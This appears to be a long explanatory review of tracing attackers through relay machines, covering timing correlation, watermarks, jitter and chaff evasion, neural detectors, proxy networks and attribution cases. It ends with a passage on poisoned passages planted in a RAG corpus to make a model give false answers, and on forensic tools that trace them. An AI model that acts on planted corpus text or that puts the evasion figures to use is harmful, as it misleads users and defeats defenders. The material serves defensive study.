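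The two methods together found 79 pairs, of which the timing method found 94%. Its true detection rate may be lower, since pairs that both methods missed are not counted. Zhang and Paxson also used the Berkeley recording to compare 75 combinations of settings, so it was not an entirely independent test of the settings they chose, though they reported comparable performance on other recordings. None of these results show how the method performs against someone who disguises the timing, for example by adding delays or extra packets.

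### Most stepping stones are innocent

Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day in Berkeley's traffic, virtually all of them legitimate, though they had expected most to indicate an intruder. Some users went through a Berkeley machine because the computer they wanted to reach trusted Berkeley's machines but not outside ones. Others seemed to do it from habit. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley, which added hundreds of milliseconds of delay, more than the 80-millisecond window allowed.

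A site that wants to detect intruders therefore needs rules about which relayed logins to allow. *Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026) still lists the difficulty of telling benign relays from hostile ones among the limitations of such methods.

The laboratory nevertheless made the program part of its routine security work, using it to detect exposed passwords, and it produced numerous alerts every day. If someone logs into a machine over unencrypted Telnet and continues from there with SSH, the password or passphrase for the SSH connection probably crosses the Telnet connection in readable form. The timing method can find such pairs of connections because it does not rely on their content. Zhang and Paxson had also traced at least one break-in to a passphrase exposed in this way at another site.

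Innocent relays are less of an obstacle in tracing a known attack, because investigators already know that one connection is hostile and only need to find the connection that matches it. Zhang and Paxson describe how, after an attack, the victim could contact the last site the attack passed through, and that site could search its stored traffic for the matching incoming connection. In the payroll case, the company would contact the dental practice, whose records would lead to the university, and the university's records would lead to the laptop.

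Each of them must have stored the traffic before anyone knew it would matter. At Berkeley, the 20,000 interactive login connections made in a day took up about one gigabyte. A small dental practice may well store nothing, and the trace would then stop there. Even if investigators reached the laptop and found no earlier connection, they could not be sure that the chain began there, because the attacker might have reached it over a link that nobody monitored.

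### Adding a pattern to the timing

Zhang and Paxson's method relies on naturally occurring pauses, but they also suggested that a site could create them. It could occasionally delay its interactive traffic by half a second and check whether the delay also appeared on another connection. They credited the idea to discussions with Stuart Staniford-Chen and Felix Wu.

Wang and Reeves developed a more systematic form of this idea in 2003, in *Robust Correlation of Encrypted Attack Traffic through Stepping Stones by Manipulation of Interpacket Delays*. The defender slightly delays selected packets so that the gaps between packets contain a pattern, called a timing watermark, that a monitor elsewhere can recognise. This works on encrypted connections because nobody needs to read or change the contents. The relay must preserve these gaps, and *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* reports that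 in interactive sessions it does, after some filtering, whether or not the connections are encrypted.

A gap between packets can carry information. In a simplified example, the defender measures each gap in steps of 100 milliseconds, rounded to the nearest whole step. An even number of steps stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. Suppose the defender wants to send a 1, but the next gap would be 430 milliseconds, which rounds to four steps. The defender delays the second packet by 70 milliseconds, making the gap 500 milliseconds, or five steps. If network delays change the gap to 520 milliseconds, it still rounds to five steps, and the monitor correctly reads a 1.

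The monitor would misread the gap if delays changed it by more than 50 milliseconds. Larger steps would tolerate more variation, but the defender would have to hold some packets longer, and the attacker might notice. The defender can instead repeat the pattern or accept a few errors.

The number of wrong digits a monitor should accept depends on the risk of a false match. If each gap on an unrelated connection is equally likely to give a 0 or a 1, the chance that the connection reproduces a pattern of 20 digits exactly is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the monitor accepts up to two wrong digits, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 acceptable patterns, and the chance rises to about one in 5,000. That may be low enough for comparing a few suspicious connections, but it would produce many false matches among millions of connections.

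In the payroll case, the company could put the pattern into its server's replies, which travel through the dental practice and the university to the attacker's laptop. A monitor at the university could look for the pattern in the traffic arriving from the dental practice and in the traffic leaving for the laptop. The company would have to add this watermark while the attacker was still connected.

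A watermark lets investigators concentrate on one connection they already suspect, whereas a purely passive system has to compare all traffic all the time. However, watermarking interferes with live traffic, and Mathews and colleagues note that attackers have devised ways to detect and neutralise watermarks. In some later schemes, called "non-blind", the detector uses recorded features of the original traffic as well as the added pattern.

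### Putting the connections in order

Matching identifies the connections that belong to the same session. To find the attacker, investigators also need to know the order in which the attacker opened them. Wang calls the task of finding this order serialization and shows that even a perfect set of matches may not be enough to determine it.

The payroll case has only one possible order, because the attacker entered and left each stepping stone once. The problem arises when an attacker passes through the same machine more than once. One of Wang's examples has six connections. With letters for the machines, they are A→B, B→C, C→D, D→B, B→D and D→E, where the attacker is at A and the victim is E. Two different routes use each connection exactly once:

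- A → B → C → D → B → D → E
- A → B → D → B → C → D → E

Both routes start at A, so an investigator who can observe all six connections will find the attacker without knowing which route is correct. But suppose the investigator can observe only the connections at B. Two come in, from A and D, and two go out, to C and D. The matching method correctly groups all four into the same session, but it doesn't determine whether A or D is closer to the attacker. Choosing D would lead the investigator to a later part of the attacker's route. Wang considers the direction critically important because stepping stones can be thousands of miles apart and under different jurisdictions, so a tracing system may cover only part of a chain.

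Exact times for all the connections would show their order, but comparing them would require synchronised clocks across many organisations. Wang notes that not all machines have such clocks, that network delays complicate the comparison, and that an attacker could interfere with the synchronisation.

Wang's solution needs only the order in which connections started at each machine. An attacker has to enter a machine before leaving it, so incoming and outgoing connections alternate. Starting from the first incoming connection on a machine's list, the investigator can therefore pair the first entry with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. If the attacker took the first of the two routes, the records would look like this:

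| Machine | Connections in order of starting | Resulting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| B | A→B, B→C, D→B, B→D | A→B with B→C; D→B with B→D |
| C | B→C, C→D | B→C with C→D |
| D | C→D, D→B, B→D, D→E | C→D with D→B; B→D with D→E |

Each pair starts with the connection that ended the previous pair, so together they give the order of connections: A→B, B→C, C→D, D→B, B→D, D→E. The second route would need A→B to lead to B→D, and no such pair exists. B's records alone are enough to show the right direction. They don't show what happened between the connection to C and the return from D, but the connection from A started first, so A is closer to the attacker.

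Wang proves that this procedure gives a single order if the pairs from every stepping stone are complete and correct, but real matching methods make mistakes. If a monitor at B missed the connection to C, B's list would be A→B, D→B, B→D, and the rule would wrongly pair the two incoming connections. An investigator could tell that a connection was missing, because two incoming connections should not follow each other, but would have to find it to reconstruct the full route.

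## How well can an attacker hide the match between two connections?

In the payroll example, the university's server forwarded most of the attacker's keystrokes within 40 milliseconds, so the pauses on its incoming and outgoing connections matched. An attacker who expects this monitoring can install a program on the server that adds a random delay, known as jitter, before forwarding each packet. If the delays range up to two seconds, few idle periods on the two connections will end within 80 milliseconds of each other, and Zhang and Paxson's test will usually miss the pair.

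The program can also send dummy packets, called chaff, which the machine at the other end of the connection discards. The chaff therefore appears on one connection but not the next, and if the connection is encrypted, a monitor cannot easily tell it from real packets.

Delays make the session tedious to use, and chaff takes up bandwidth and may itself look odd. How well the attacker can hide depends on how much delay and chaff they can tolerate.

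### What a limited delay leaves visible

Someone typing commands on a distant machine has to see each result before typing the next command, and will wait only so long. *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection* (Donoho, Flesia and colleagues, 2002) calls the longest acceptable wait the maximum tolerable delay, usually written Δ. The paper shows that jitter within this limit can hide the match between two connections over short periods, but not over long ones.

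Suppose Δ is two seconds and a monitor counts the packets on each connection. If it counts them second by second, jitter moves many packets into a different second, and the two lists of counts may look unrelated. If it counts minute by minute, only packets that arrive in the last two seconds of a minute can move into the next one. An attacker who sends 120, 8, 95 and 40 packets in four consecutive minutes might produce counts of 117, 11, 93 and 42 on the outgoing connection. An unrelated user is unlikely to be busy and idle in the same minutes.

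Longer intervals help the monitor further, because the number of packets that can move across a boundary stays the same while the difference between busy and quiet intervals tends to grow. Donoho and colleagues compared connections at many time scales using wavelets, a mathematical tool that separates the rapid fluctuations in a signal from the slow ones.

Chaff sent at random adds noise to these counts but leaves the pattern of busy and quiet minutes intact. An attacker could hide the match better by sending most of the chaff in the quiet minutes, which would level the counts.

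### How many packets a monitor needs

Donoho and colleagues showed that a match survives in a sufficiently long connection. In 2004, Blum, Song and Venkataraman proved how many packets are enough to find it, with a limit on the risk of accusing an innocent pair. *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections*, a later paper, uses three assumptions of the same kind:

- If two connections belong to one chain, each incoming packet corresponds to exactly one outgoing packet, which leaves at most Δ later.
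- The attacker can send at most p packets in any period of length Δ.
- Unrelated connections are independent Poisson processes, meaning that packets arrive at random around an average rate and neither connection affects the other.

Under these assumptions, a monitor only has to count the packets on each connection, starting from zero, and subtract the outgoing count from the incoming one. Any packet still waiting inside the stepping stone arrived within the last Δ, so at most p packets can be waiting at once. For two connections in the same chain, the difference therefore always stays between −p and p. It can be negative because some packets may already have been waiting when the count began.

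For two unrelated connections with the same average rate, the next packet is equally likely to appear on either one. The difference therefore goes up or down by one at random, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin, and sooner or later it leaves the range. On average this takes (p + 1)² packets. The wait can be more than twice its average in at most half of all cases, so after 2(p + 1)² packets an unrelated pair has at most a 50% chance of still looking like a match. The monitor then resets the counts and starts another round. Each round at least halves the risk of a false match, so to reduce it to δ the monitor needs at most

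n = 2(p + 1)² × log₂(1/δ)

packets. If p is 10, one round takes 242 packets. Ten rounds, or 2,420 packets, reduce the risk to less than one in 1,000, and twenty rounds reduce it to less than one in a million. An attacker who accepts a longer delay makes the monitor's task harder, because more packets can then be waiting. If p rises from 10 to 20, each round takes 882 packets.

The limit on false matches holds only as far as innocent traffic resembles independent random streams. Real traffic does not quite fit this model, because people type in bursts with long pauses, and two unrelated automated programs may run on the same schedule.

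The simple counting test is also easy to defeat with chaff. With p at 10, eleven dummy packets on one connection can push the difference out of the range. Blum, Song and Venkataraman therefore calculated how much chaff an attacker would need to evade detection. If the monitor in the example allowed a difference of 20 instead of 10, the test would tolerate up to ten dummy packets per round. But each round would take 882 packets, so the test would tolerate chaff only up to about 1% of the traffic.

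### The cheapest perfect disguise

An attacker who controls the timing of both connections can make them statistically independent, so that no analysis of the timing can link them. The attacker draws up two independent random schedules in advance, one for each connection, and sends packets only at the scheduled times. Real packets go out where a time on the incoming schedule can be paired with one on the outgoing schedule within the next Δ. The attacker sends dummy packets at the unpaired times.

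The number of dummies this requires depends on how patient the attacker is. *Anonymous Networking amidst Eavesdroppers* (2007) treats the delay from one packet to the next as a random walk between zero and Δ. If the walk reaches Δ, an incoming packet has no outgoing place in time. If it reaches zero, an outgoing place has no packet to carry. When both schedules are Poisson processes with the same average rate λ, the share of packets on each connection that must be dummies works out at

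1 / (1 + λΔ).

At five packets per second and a delay of up to two seconds, λΔ is 10, so one packet in eleven (about 9%) has to be a dummy. If the attacker will wait only 0.2 seconds, the share rises to 50%. The paper cites a proof that no other way of pairing the packets needs fewer dummies.

A longer chain is harder to disguise, because each real packet needs a place on the schedule of every connection and the total delay must still be tolerable. *Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff* (He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong, 2006) proposed using this against attackers by randomising when packets are sent across a network. It showed that an attacker whose delay is limited would then need a large amount of chaff to escape detection completely.

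The disguise could also attract attention, even if nobody can find the matching connection. It can make a login session send packets at a steady average rate for hours, with none of the pauses of a person reading and thinking.

### Eight detectors on the same data

For years researchers tested their detectors mainly on private data, so nobody could compare the results directly. In *Evading stepping-stone detection with enough chaff* (2020), Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall rebuilt eight detectors and tested them all on the same traffic. They simulated chains of four stepping stones joined by SSH, with a script that entered common commands and paused as a human user would. They recorded 30,000 pairs of connections without disguise, 30,000 with delays and 30,000 with chaff, and added 100,000 pairs of innocent traffic. Every connection carried more than 1,500 packets.

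One of the eight was DeepCorr, which Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) developed for Tor. Tor is an anonymity network that relays its users' traffic through several machines, so linking the two ends of a Tor connection is much like matching connections across stepping stones. Earlier methods used standard statistical formulas to measure how similar two connections were. Nasr and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 25,000 Tor connections to learn how Tor distorts the timing and size of packets. With 300 packets from each connection and a false positive rate of 0.1%, DeepCorr found 80% of the true pairs, while earlier methods found less than 5%.

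Clausen and colleagues set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.4% and then delayed the packets leaving the last stepping stone by up to 1.5 seconds. DeepCorr's detection rate fell only slightly, but several other detectors became useless. A timing watermark survived delays of up to 0.5 seconds, although its developers had claimed 1.4 seconds. Clausen and colleagues thought this might be because they used slightly smaller timing steps. Two other detectors, which look for signs of disguise instead of a matching connection, detected the longer delays fairly reliably.

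Chaff was more effective, and all eight detectors performed poorly once the dummy packets outnumbered the real ones. The developers of four of them had claimed some resistance to chaff, but had tested it with smaller amounts. The two that search for disguise had particular difficulty with genuine video streams, because the researchers had made the chaff resemble them. After adjustment for the amount of each kind of traffic, these streams accounted for 47% of one detector's false alarms and 63% of the other's.

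### ESPRESSO

In 2026, Mathews and colleagues tested ESPRESSO, a newer neural network that was also first developed for Tor. Its input is 36 seconds of traffic from each connection, divided into 1,200 intervals of 30 milliseconds. For each interval, it receives the number of packets and bytes in each direction and a few figures calculated from them. The hundredth interval covers the same moment on both connections, whereas the hundredth packets may not correspond because relays often split or merge packets.

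The network turns each connection into a series of vectors, arranged so that connections from the same chain get similar ones. It learns this from groups of three connections: one entering the first stepping stone (a), one reaching the target through the same chain (s), and one from a different chain (u). Training reduces the quantity

L = max(0, d(a, s) − d(a, u) + α),

where d is the distance between two connections' vectors and α is a safety margin. Suppose the matching connections are 0.4 apart, the unrelated ones are 0.6 apart and α is 0.5. L is then 0.3, and training adjusts the network to bring a and s closer together or move a and u further apart. L reaches zero once the unrelated connection is at least 0.5 further away than the matching one. After training, a second, smaller network compares the vectors of two connections and decides whether they match.

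No public recordings contained enough detail for this training, so Mathews and colleagues generated their own. They simulated chains with one to three stepping stones and sent bursts of data through them, basing the burst sizes and the pauses between bursts on SSH traffic recorded at a hacking competition. They produced five sets of at least 10,000 chains. Four sets each used a single method at every relay: SSH, SOCAT (a program that forwards data over plain TCP), ICMP (the protocol behind the "ping" test), or DNS (with the data hidden in name lookups). In the fifth, each connection used a method chosen at random.

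The researchers tested ESPRESSO in two modes. In host mode, it compares the connections that enter and leave one machine. In network mode, it compares traffic entering a network with traffic leaving one of its machines, and the session may have passed through other machines in between. The table gives the share of true pairs that ESPRESSO found at two false positive rates.

| Relay method | Host mode, 0.1% | Host mode, 0.001% | Network mode, 0.1% | Network mode, 0.001% |
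|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 99.6% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 71.0% |
| SOCAT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ICMP | 100% | 96.6% | 99.2% | 71.4% |
| DNS | 91.6% | 6.4% | 13.2% | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 99.2% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 17.4% |

For SSH, SOCAT and ICMP, ESPRESSO found more than 99% of the true pairs in network mode at a false positive rate of 0.1%. DeepCoFFEA, an earlier neural network that Mathews and colleagues used for comparison, found 32% of the SSH pairs under the same conditions. Much of the improvement seems to come from the input, because a modified version of DeepCoFFEA that received the same timed intervals as ESPRESSO came close to its results for most relay methods.

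Connections that hid data in DNS lookups were much harder to match. The program that hid the data exchanges messages by polling, so data may wait for the next poll, which makes the original bursts difficult to recognise. DNS connections also explain much of the poor result for mixed chains. Mathews and colleagues found more than 95% of the pairs at a false positive rate below 0.001% after they removed every chain with a DNS connection and added a training step that compares how the vectors change over time.

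They then disguised the SSH traffic. The next table shows the results in network mode at a false positive rate of 0.001%. In every row except the first, they added as many dummy packets as real ones.

| Disguise | True pairs found |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0% |
| Chaff only | 49.6% |
| Chaff, and 25% of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 16.8% |
| Chaff, and 50% of packets delayed by up to 0.5 seconds | 5.4% |
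| Chaff, and 75% of packets delayed by up to 1 second | 0.4% |

ESPRESSO coped fairly well with chaff but failed when the attacker also added jitter. This is nearly the reverse of DeepCorr's performance in the earlier comparison, but the tests differed too much to show which network is more robust. Clausen and colleagues allowed a false positive rate 400 times as high and used a different kind of chaff. ESPRESSO's failure is compatible with Donoho and colleagues' result, because their argument concerns long connections and ESPRESSO examines only 36 seconds.

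### Ten true pairs in a million

Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms, because a monitor has to compare a great many pairs of connections. Mathews and colleagues imagine a gateway that handles a million pairs an hour, of which ten belong to real chains. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms an hour. A rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000, and a rate of 0.001% about ten.

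ESPRESSO's results in network mode show what this means for an analyst.

| Traffic | False positive rate | True pairs found per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| SSH | 0.001% | 7.1 | 10 | 42% |
| Mixed | 0.001% | 1.7 | 10 | 15% |
| SSH with chaff and the heaviest jitter | 0.001% | 0.04 | 10 | 0.4% |

In the last case, the analyst would find one true pair about every 25 hours, among some 250 false alarms.

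ESPRESSO could raise more false alarms on a real network. All the unrelated pairs in the test came from other simulated chains, so the test didn't measure how well ESPRESSO distinguishes an attack from web browsing, file transfers or an administrator's ordinary work. Mathews and colleagues call the reliance on synthetic data the most significant limitation of their study.

A correct match may still be an innocent relay. Mathews and colleagues therefore suggest using the length of the chain to decide which matches to investigate first, because administrators rarely need more than one intermediate machine and attackers have a reason to use several. A separate neural network estimated the number of machines correctly in 92% of cases for SSH and 79% for mixed chains. The simulated chains had at most three stepping stones, so the test did not include the five- or six-connection chains that they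 consider most suspicious.

Investigators tracing a known attack get fewer false matches because they have only one connection to match. If 200 connections had entered the dental practice's computer, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 0.2 false matches on average.

But a complete trace requires a correct match at every stepping stone. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Mathews and colleagues identified every link in 99.2% of the SSH chains and 75.8% of the mixed ones. At 0.001%, they still identified every link in 93.8% of the SSH chains, but in none of the mixed ones.

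### When there is nothing to compare

All these methods look for a live session passing through a relay. The payroll attacker could avoid one by uploading a small program to the dental practice's computer, logging out, and letting the program delete the records at three in the morning. The program runs without anyone typing, so the limit on delay no longer applies. The attack may come hours after the upload, and a single short transfer may have carried all the instructions. Even perfect recordings of both connections might then share no pattern.

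Even for a live session, somebody must have recorded the traffic on both sides of the relay. Some detectors need traffic from only one connection. They measure how long replies take, because a command that passes through more machines usually takes longer to answer. Clausen and colleagues found these methods significantly less accurate than the others, though they worked better on longer chains. Even from a correct estimate, the company would learn only that there were more machines in the chain, and perhaps how many, but not their addresses.

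## How do investigators get past relays in practice?

When investigators get past a relay, it is often because the people who run a network looked up where a connection came from, or because the attacker left evidence outside the traffic. Automated matching of connections has rarely been enough on its own.

### The Berkeley intruder

In August 1986, the accounting records for a computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory did not balance because someone had created a user account without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes the investigation that followed. Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder keep using the computer and attached printers to its incoming lines to record every keystroke. The intruder had full control of the computer but could not detect the printers because they were separate from it.

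The printouts showed that the intruder used the laboratory mainly as a stepping stone to a US military network. Over ten months, the intruder attacked about 450 computers and got into more than 30.

Stoll needed help from one operator after another to find the source. The connections reached the laboratory over Tymnet, a commercial data network, and the first traces led to a port in nearby Oakland that customers dialled into. With a court order and the telephone company's help, the investigators traced the calls to a modem at a defence contractor in Virginia. This did not identify the caller, because any user of the contractor's internal network could dial out.

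When the contractor restricted its modems, the intruder switched to other routes. Tymnet could now obtain the full calling addresses within seconds. The addresses pointed to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and to a public dial-up modem in another German city, which TIME's *A Bold Raid on Computer Security* identifies as Hannover. The intruder had taken control of the Bremen university's system and switched off its accounting. Once the university recognised the problem, it traced the connections to the same city as the public modem.

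Tymnet's connections used X.25, a standard under which the network sets up a circuit between the two ends before carrying any data. While the circuit was open, the operator could look up who had called, so no one had to compare traffic. Internet routers have no such circuit.

Live traces depend on people who are ready to carry them out. The intruder might appear at any time and seldom stayed for more than a few minutes, so the laboratory's alarms paged the operators automatically. If the intruder appeared at 4:00 a.m., Stoll was logged in and talking to the FBI by 4:02, while technicians in Germany waited for the signal.

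Even so, the connections were too short for the technicians to trace them further than the city. Stoll's team therefore wrote fake memos about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, and left them where the intruder would find them. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace.

The fake files also mentioned more documents, available by post from a fictitious secretary. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the secretary asking to join the mailing list and receive classified information. Stoll concluded that the invented text had travelled from someone in Germany to a contact in the United States. Tracing the laboratory's connections could not have revealed this link.

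The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls to modems around the United States. By comparing the bills with other sites' logs, Stoll identified more targets and found that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed them. Most of the activity took place around noon in California, which is nine in the evening in Germany. The intruder also sometimes chose German passwords, and the delay before data was acknowledged suggested a source overseas. These clues baffled the team because they were convinced that the intruder was a Berkeley student.

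Technicians and system managers cooperated well, but government agencies were harder to involve. A common response was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." Police showed little interest until someone could estimate the losses, and the FBI became much more interested after new laws gave it clearer grounds for prosecution. The trace took nearly a year, and the authorities had apprehended some suspects by the time Stoll's article appeared.

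### Relays for hire

The Berkeley intruder had to find and break into each relay, but attackers can now rent relays that someone else has prepared. A residential proxy network sells the use of household Internet connections, so a customer's traffic appears to come from a home. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, reports that the proxy software comes in off-brand streaming boxes, phone apps, browser extensions and pirated games.

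Some devices are already relays when their owners buy them. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google and other investigators held a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible for malicious software in more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The software let several proxy services resell the owners' IP addresses.

State-backed hackers use similar networks. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in nine other countries, concludes that most hackers linked to China now use large networks of hacked routers and other devices, and that outside suppliers provide these networks. Security researchers call them operational relay box (ORB) networks.

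An attacker typically connects to an entry node, often a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hacked devices and leaves through an exit node, usually in the same region as the target. An American victim may therefore see a connection from an American home. Constantin (2026) reports in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* that most of the devices in JDY, a network linked to the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, are in the United States.

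An exit address is weak evidence of who launched an attack when many attackers share it. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in a single week of January 2026, Google observed more than 550 hacking groups using the exit addresses of IPIDEA, a residential proxy network. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Google took action to remove the network's domains that month. Investigators who correctly traced an attack to one of those addresses would still have had hundreds of groups to consider.

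An address can also go out of date before anyone investigates it. Computer Weekly reports that, according to the security company Mandiant, an address may be part of an ORB network for as little as 31 days. If it takes two months to get a court order for the records of the device at that address, the device may no longer be a relay by then. It may also never have kept a record of the connections it passed on.

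### Finding the people who run the relays

Individual relays come and go, but their operators need a way to control them all. Investigators can look for the control system without first following an attack through every relay.

In August 2026, the US Department of Justice announced it had disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms run by the Chinese group QTFY. The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data* (2026) lists NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the group's victims. QScan searched for vulnerable household and office devices, infected them and added them to QTRouter, a relay network that also included rented servers and commercial proxies.

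The relays could be anywhere, but QTRouter had to authenticate to administration servers at particular domain names. QScan's worker machines collected their tasks from one domain and sent the results to another. *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate* (Leong, 2026) reports that the domains were hard-coded into the tools. Anyone who could examine a copy of the software might therefore find the domains, whichever relays an attack had used. With court orders, the FBI could seize them and cut off access to both platforms.

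The group also reused names. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the group's members used QTFY, QT and QTCYBER for both themselves and their tools, and that several of their domain names contained "qt". Reused names help investigators connect separate tools and servers, although an impostor could copy the names.

*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that an FBI affidavit links QTFY to a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. According to The Hacker News, the company's customers include China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The network company Lumen had tracked the group for more than 18 months and worked with the FBI for about a year, roughly as long as Stoll's trace took.

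Identifying the operator of a relay network does not necessarily identify the attacker. QTFY itself used QTRouter, but so did other Chinese hackers, and Leong describes both platforms as paid services. Investigators would need further evidence to attribute a particular break-in, such as customer records or distinctive tools on the victim's machines. The operator can also be the attacker. NCSC reports that a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, managed Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The FBI judged the same company responsible for break-ins by the hacking group Flax Typhoon.

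In another case, the operator was a Nasdaq-listed company. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) describes NetNut, a residential proxy service run by the Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Three security firms linked the service to Popa, a network of at least two million devices infected with little or no consent from their owners. About two weeks later, the FBI seized hundreds of domains. *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) adds that Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control the malware. Investigators had to link a known business to the infected devices, but this did not reveal which customer had sent which attack.

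### Habits and mistakes

An attacker who uses a new relay for every attack may keep the same software, working hours or online nickname. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives examples of all three.

Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, and Duqu, which gave its users remote access to computers, shared important parts of their code. That code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Shared software is weaker evidence when one supplier provides it to several groups, because it may identify only the supplier.

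An attacker's working hours can suggest their location. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American organisations. The officers' control system was inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. This narrowed the possibilities but could not identify anyone by itself, since millions of people keep those hours.

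Domain registrations and photographs led the security company CrowdStrike to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. One of its researchers had noticed the nickname "cpyy" in a series of coordinated break-ins, and registration data connected it to someone called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings, which the researcher used to locate the headquarters.

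Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing because several sources agree. They also report that researchers disagree about such work, and that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of it. An online identity can be false, and even a genuine one may belong to someone who was not acting for an employer.

Governments can draw on sources that companies lack. In 1998, US officials discovered a large campaign of break-ins, known as Moonlight Maze, at the Defense Department, NASA, universities and other organisations. The FBI's investigators were overwhelmed at first. The Defense Department then added intercepted communications, information from human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which analysts checked for newly installed communications equipment. The digital traces had not been enough on their own, but with this additional evidence investigators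 could attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

### From a machine to a responsible party

Suppose the investigators in the payroll case trace the attack to the laptop's Internet address. An Internet provider can often use its billing records to match an address to a customer. But Clark and Landau point out that the devices in a home usually share one address, and that an address in a hotel lobby or café may serve a different person every hour.

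An FBI agent told Clark and Landau that tracing packets might lead to a physical location and perhaps to a search warrant, but that "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." Prosecutors then rely on evidence from the search and on payments. Thieves who stole card data from the payment company RBS WorldPay, for example, had to hire people to withdraw $9 million from cash machines in 49 cities. A spy may leave no such trail, because a government can use stolen plans without selling them.

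Some responses don't require identifying the person behind an attack. A diplomat may only need to know which state was responsible, and can confront its government with evidence that would not stand up in court. Clark and Landau consider an individual's identity useless for a military response.

Clark and Landau conclude that the main obstacle to deterrence is that attacks cross borders, not that tracing tools are poor. Attackers may choose relays in countries where the police are unlikely to investigate. Even a known culprit may escape punishment. In 2000, the Philippines brought no charges against the developer of the ILOVEYOU virus because it did not outlaw such acts until three months after the virus's release. Clark and Landau therefore recommend diplomacy, possibly including treaties, over a purely technical solution.

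They still want researchers to work on tracing attacks through several machines. Among other measures, they tentatively suggest that home routers could log incoming and outgoing connections, with laws to determine who may request the logs. Such logs might have helped with a hacked computer like the dental practice's. In many of today's relay networks, however, the hacked device is the router, so the attacker could alter or delete its logs.

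Rid and Buchanan object to treating attribution as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve, and cite Clark and Landau as an example of the view that it cannot be solved. This is not quite fair, because Clark and Landau think it is practical to trace an address to a person if the attack involves only one stage and local law provides a procedure.

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Its quality depends on the investigators' skill, resources and time, and on how careful the attacker is. Certainty also tends to fall as the questions become broader. Technical evidence may show exactly how an intruder entered a system, but investigators still have to judge the motive. Lin also says that every attribution involves some uncertainty, but adds that attackers can never be fully confident of staying hidden.

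According to Rid and Buchanan, governments decide how much effort an attack deserves and when the evidence is good enough to act on. More effort does not remove bias, and investigators may still favour the culprit they expected, much as Stoll's team at first overlooked the signs that pointed to Germany.

Rid and Buchanan are optimistic partly because attackers "reliably make mistakes", and the most convincing evidence in their cases usually came from such a mistake. But they draw mainly on published investigations, which are more likely to describe successes than failures. Their cases show that investigators can get past relays, but don't show how often a careful attacker escapes.

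Their argument and Clark and Landau's help explain the QTFY case. Long, well-resourced work led the FBI to a named company. But that company is in China and reportedly has Chinese state agencies as customers, so American prosecutors can expect little help there. The United States could seize the domains under its own law, but Uren doubts that Beijing will give up such networks, because they are too useful.

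## Which passage in the corpus caused a false answer?

Investigators of a relayed attack usually start from a connection that did the damage, but the operator of a RAG system often has only a question, a false answer and a corpus of perhaps millions of passages. In the pump manufacturer's case, an investor notices that the company is still trading and reports the answer as wrong. The operator then wants to know which passages led the model to answer that the company was bankrupt.

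The first passages to suspect are the five or so that the retriever gave to the model. Deleting them all would probably remove some harmless ones, and if the attacker planted more than five, the planted passages ranked just below would move up and produce the same answer. The operator therefore has to separate planted passages from harmless ones and search further down the ranking, without checking the whole corpus.

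RAGForensics and RAGOrigin are two systems for tracing a false answer to the passage that caused it. Both need the full corpus and the ability to query the retriever and the language model, but not the models' internal parameters, which an operator who rents the models from another company cannot see.

### Judging one passage at a time

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Zhang and colleagues, presents RAGForensics, which retrieves the top K passages for the reported question and gives each one separately to a language model, together with the question and the reported answer. The model must judge whether the passage "tries to induce you to generate an answer consistent with the provided response", explain its decision briefly and finish with a yes or a no.

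Zhang and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore its prior knowledge and whether the passage is true. They were concerned that a safety-trained model might otherwise react to the false or harmful content and fail to make the judgement.

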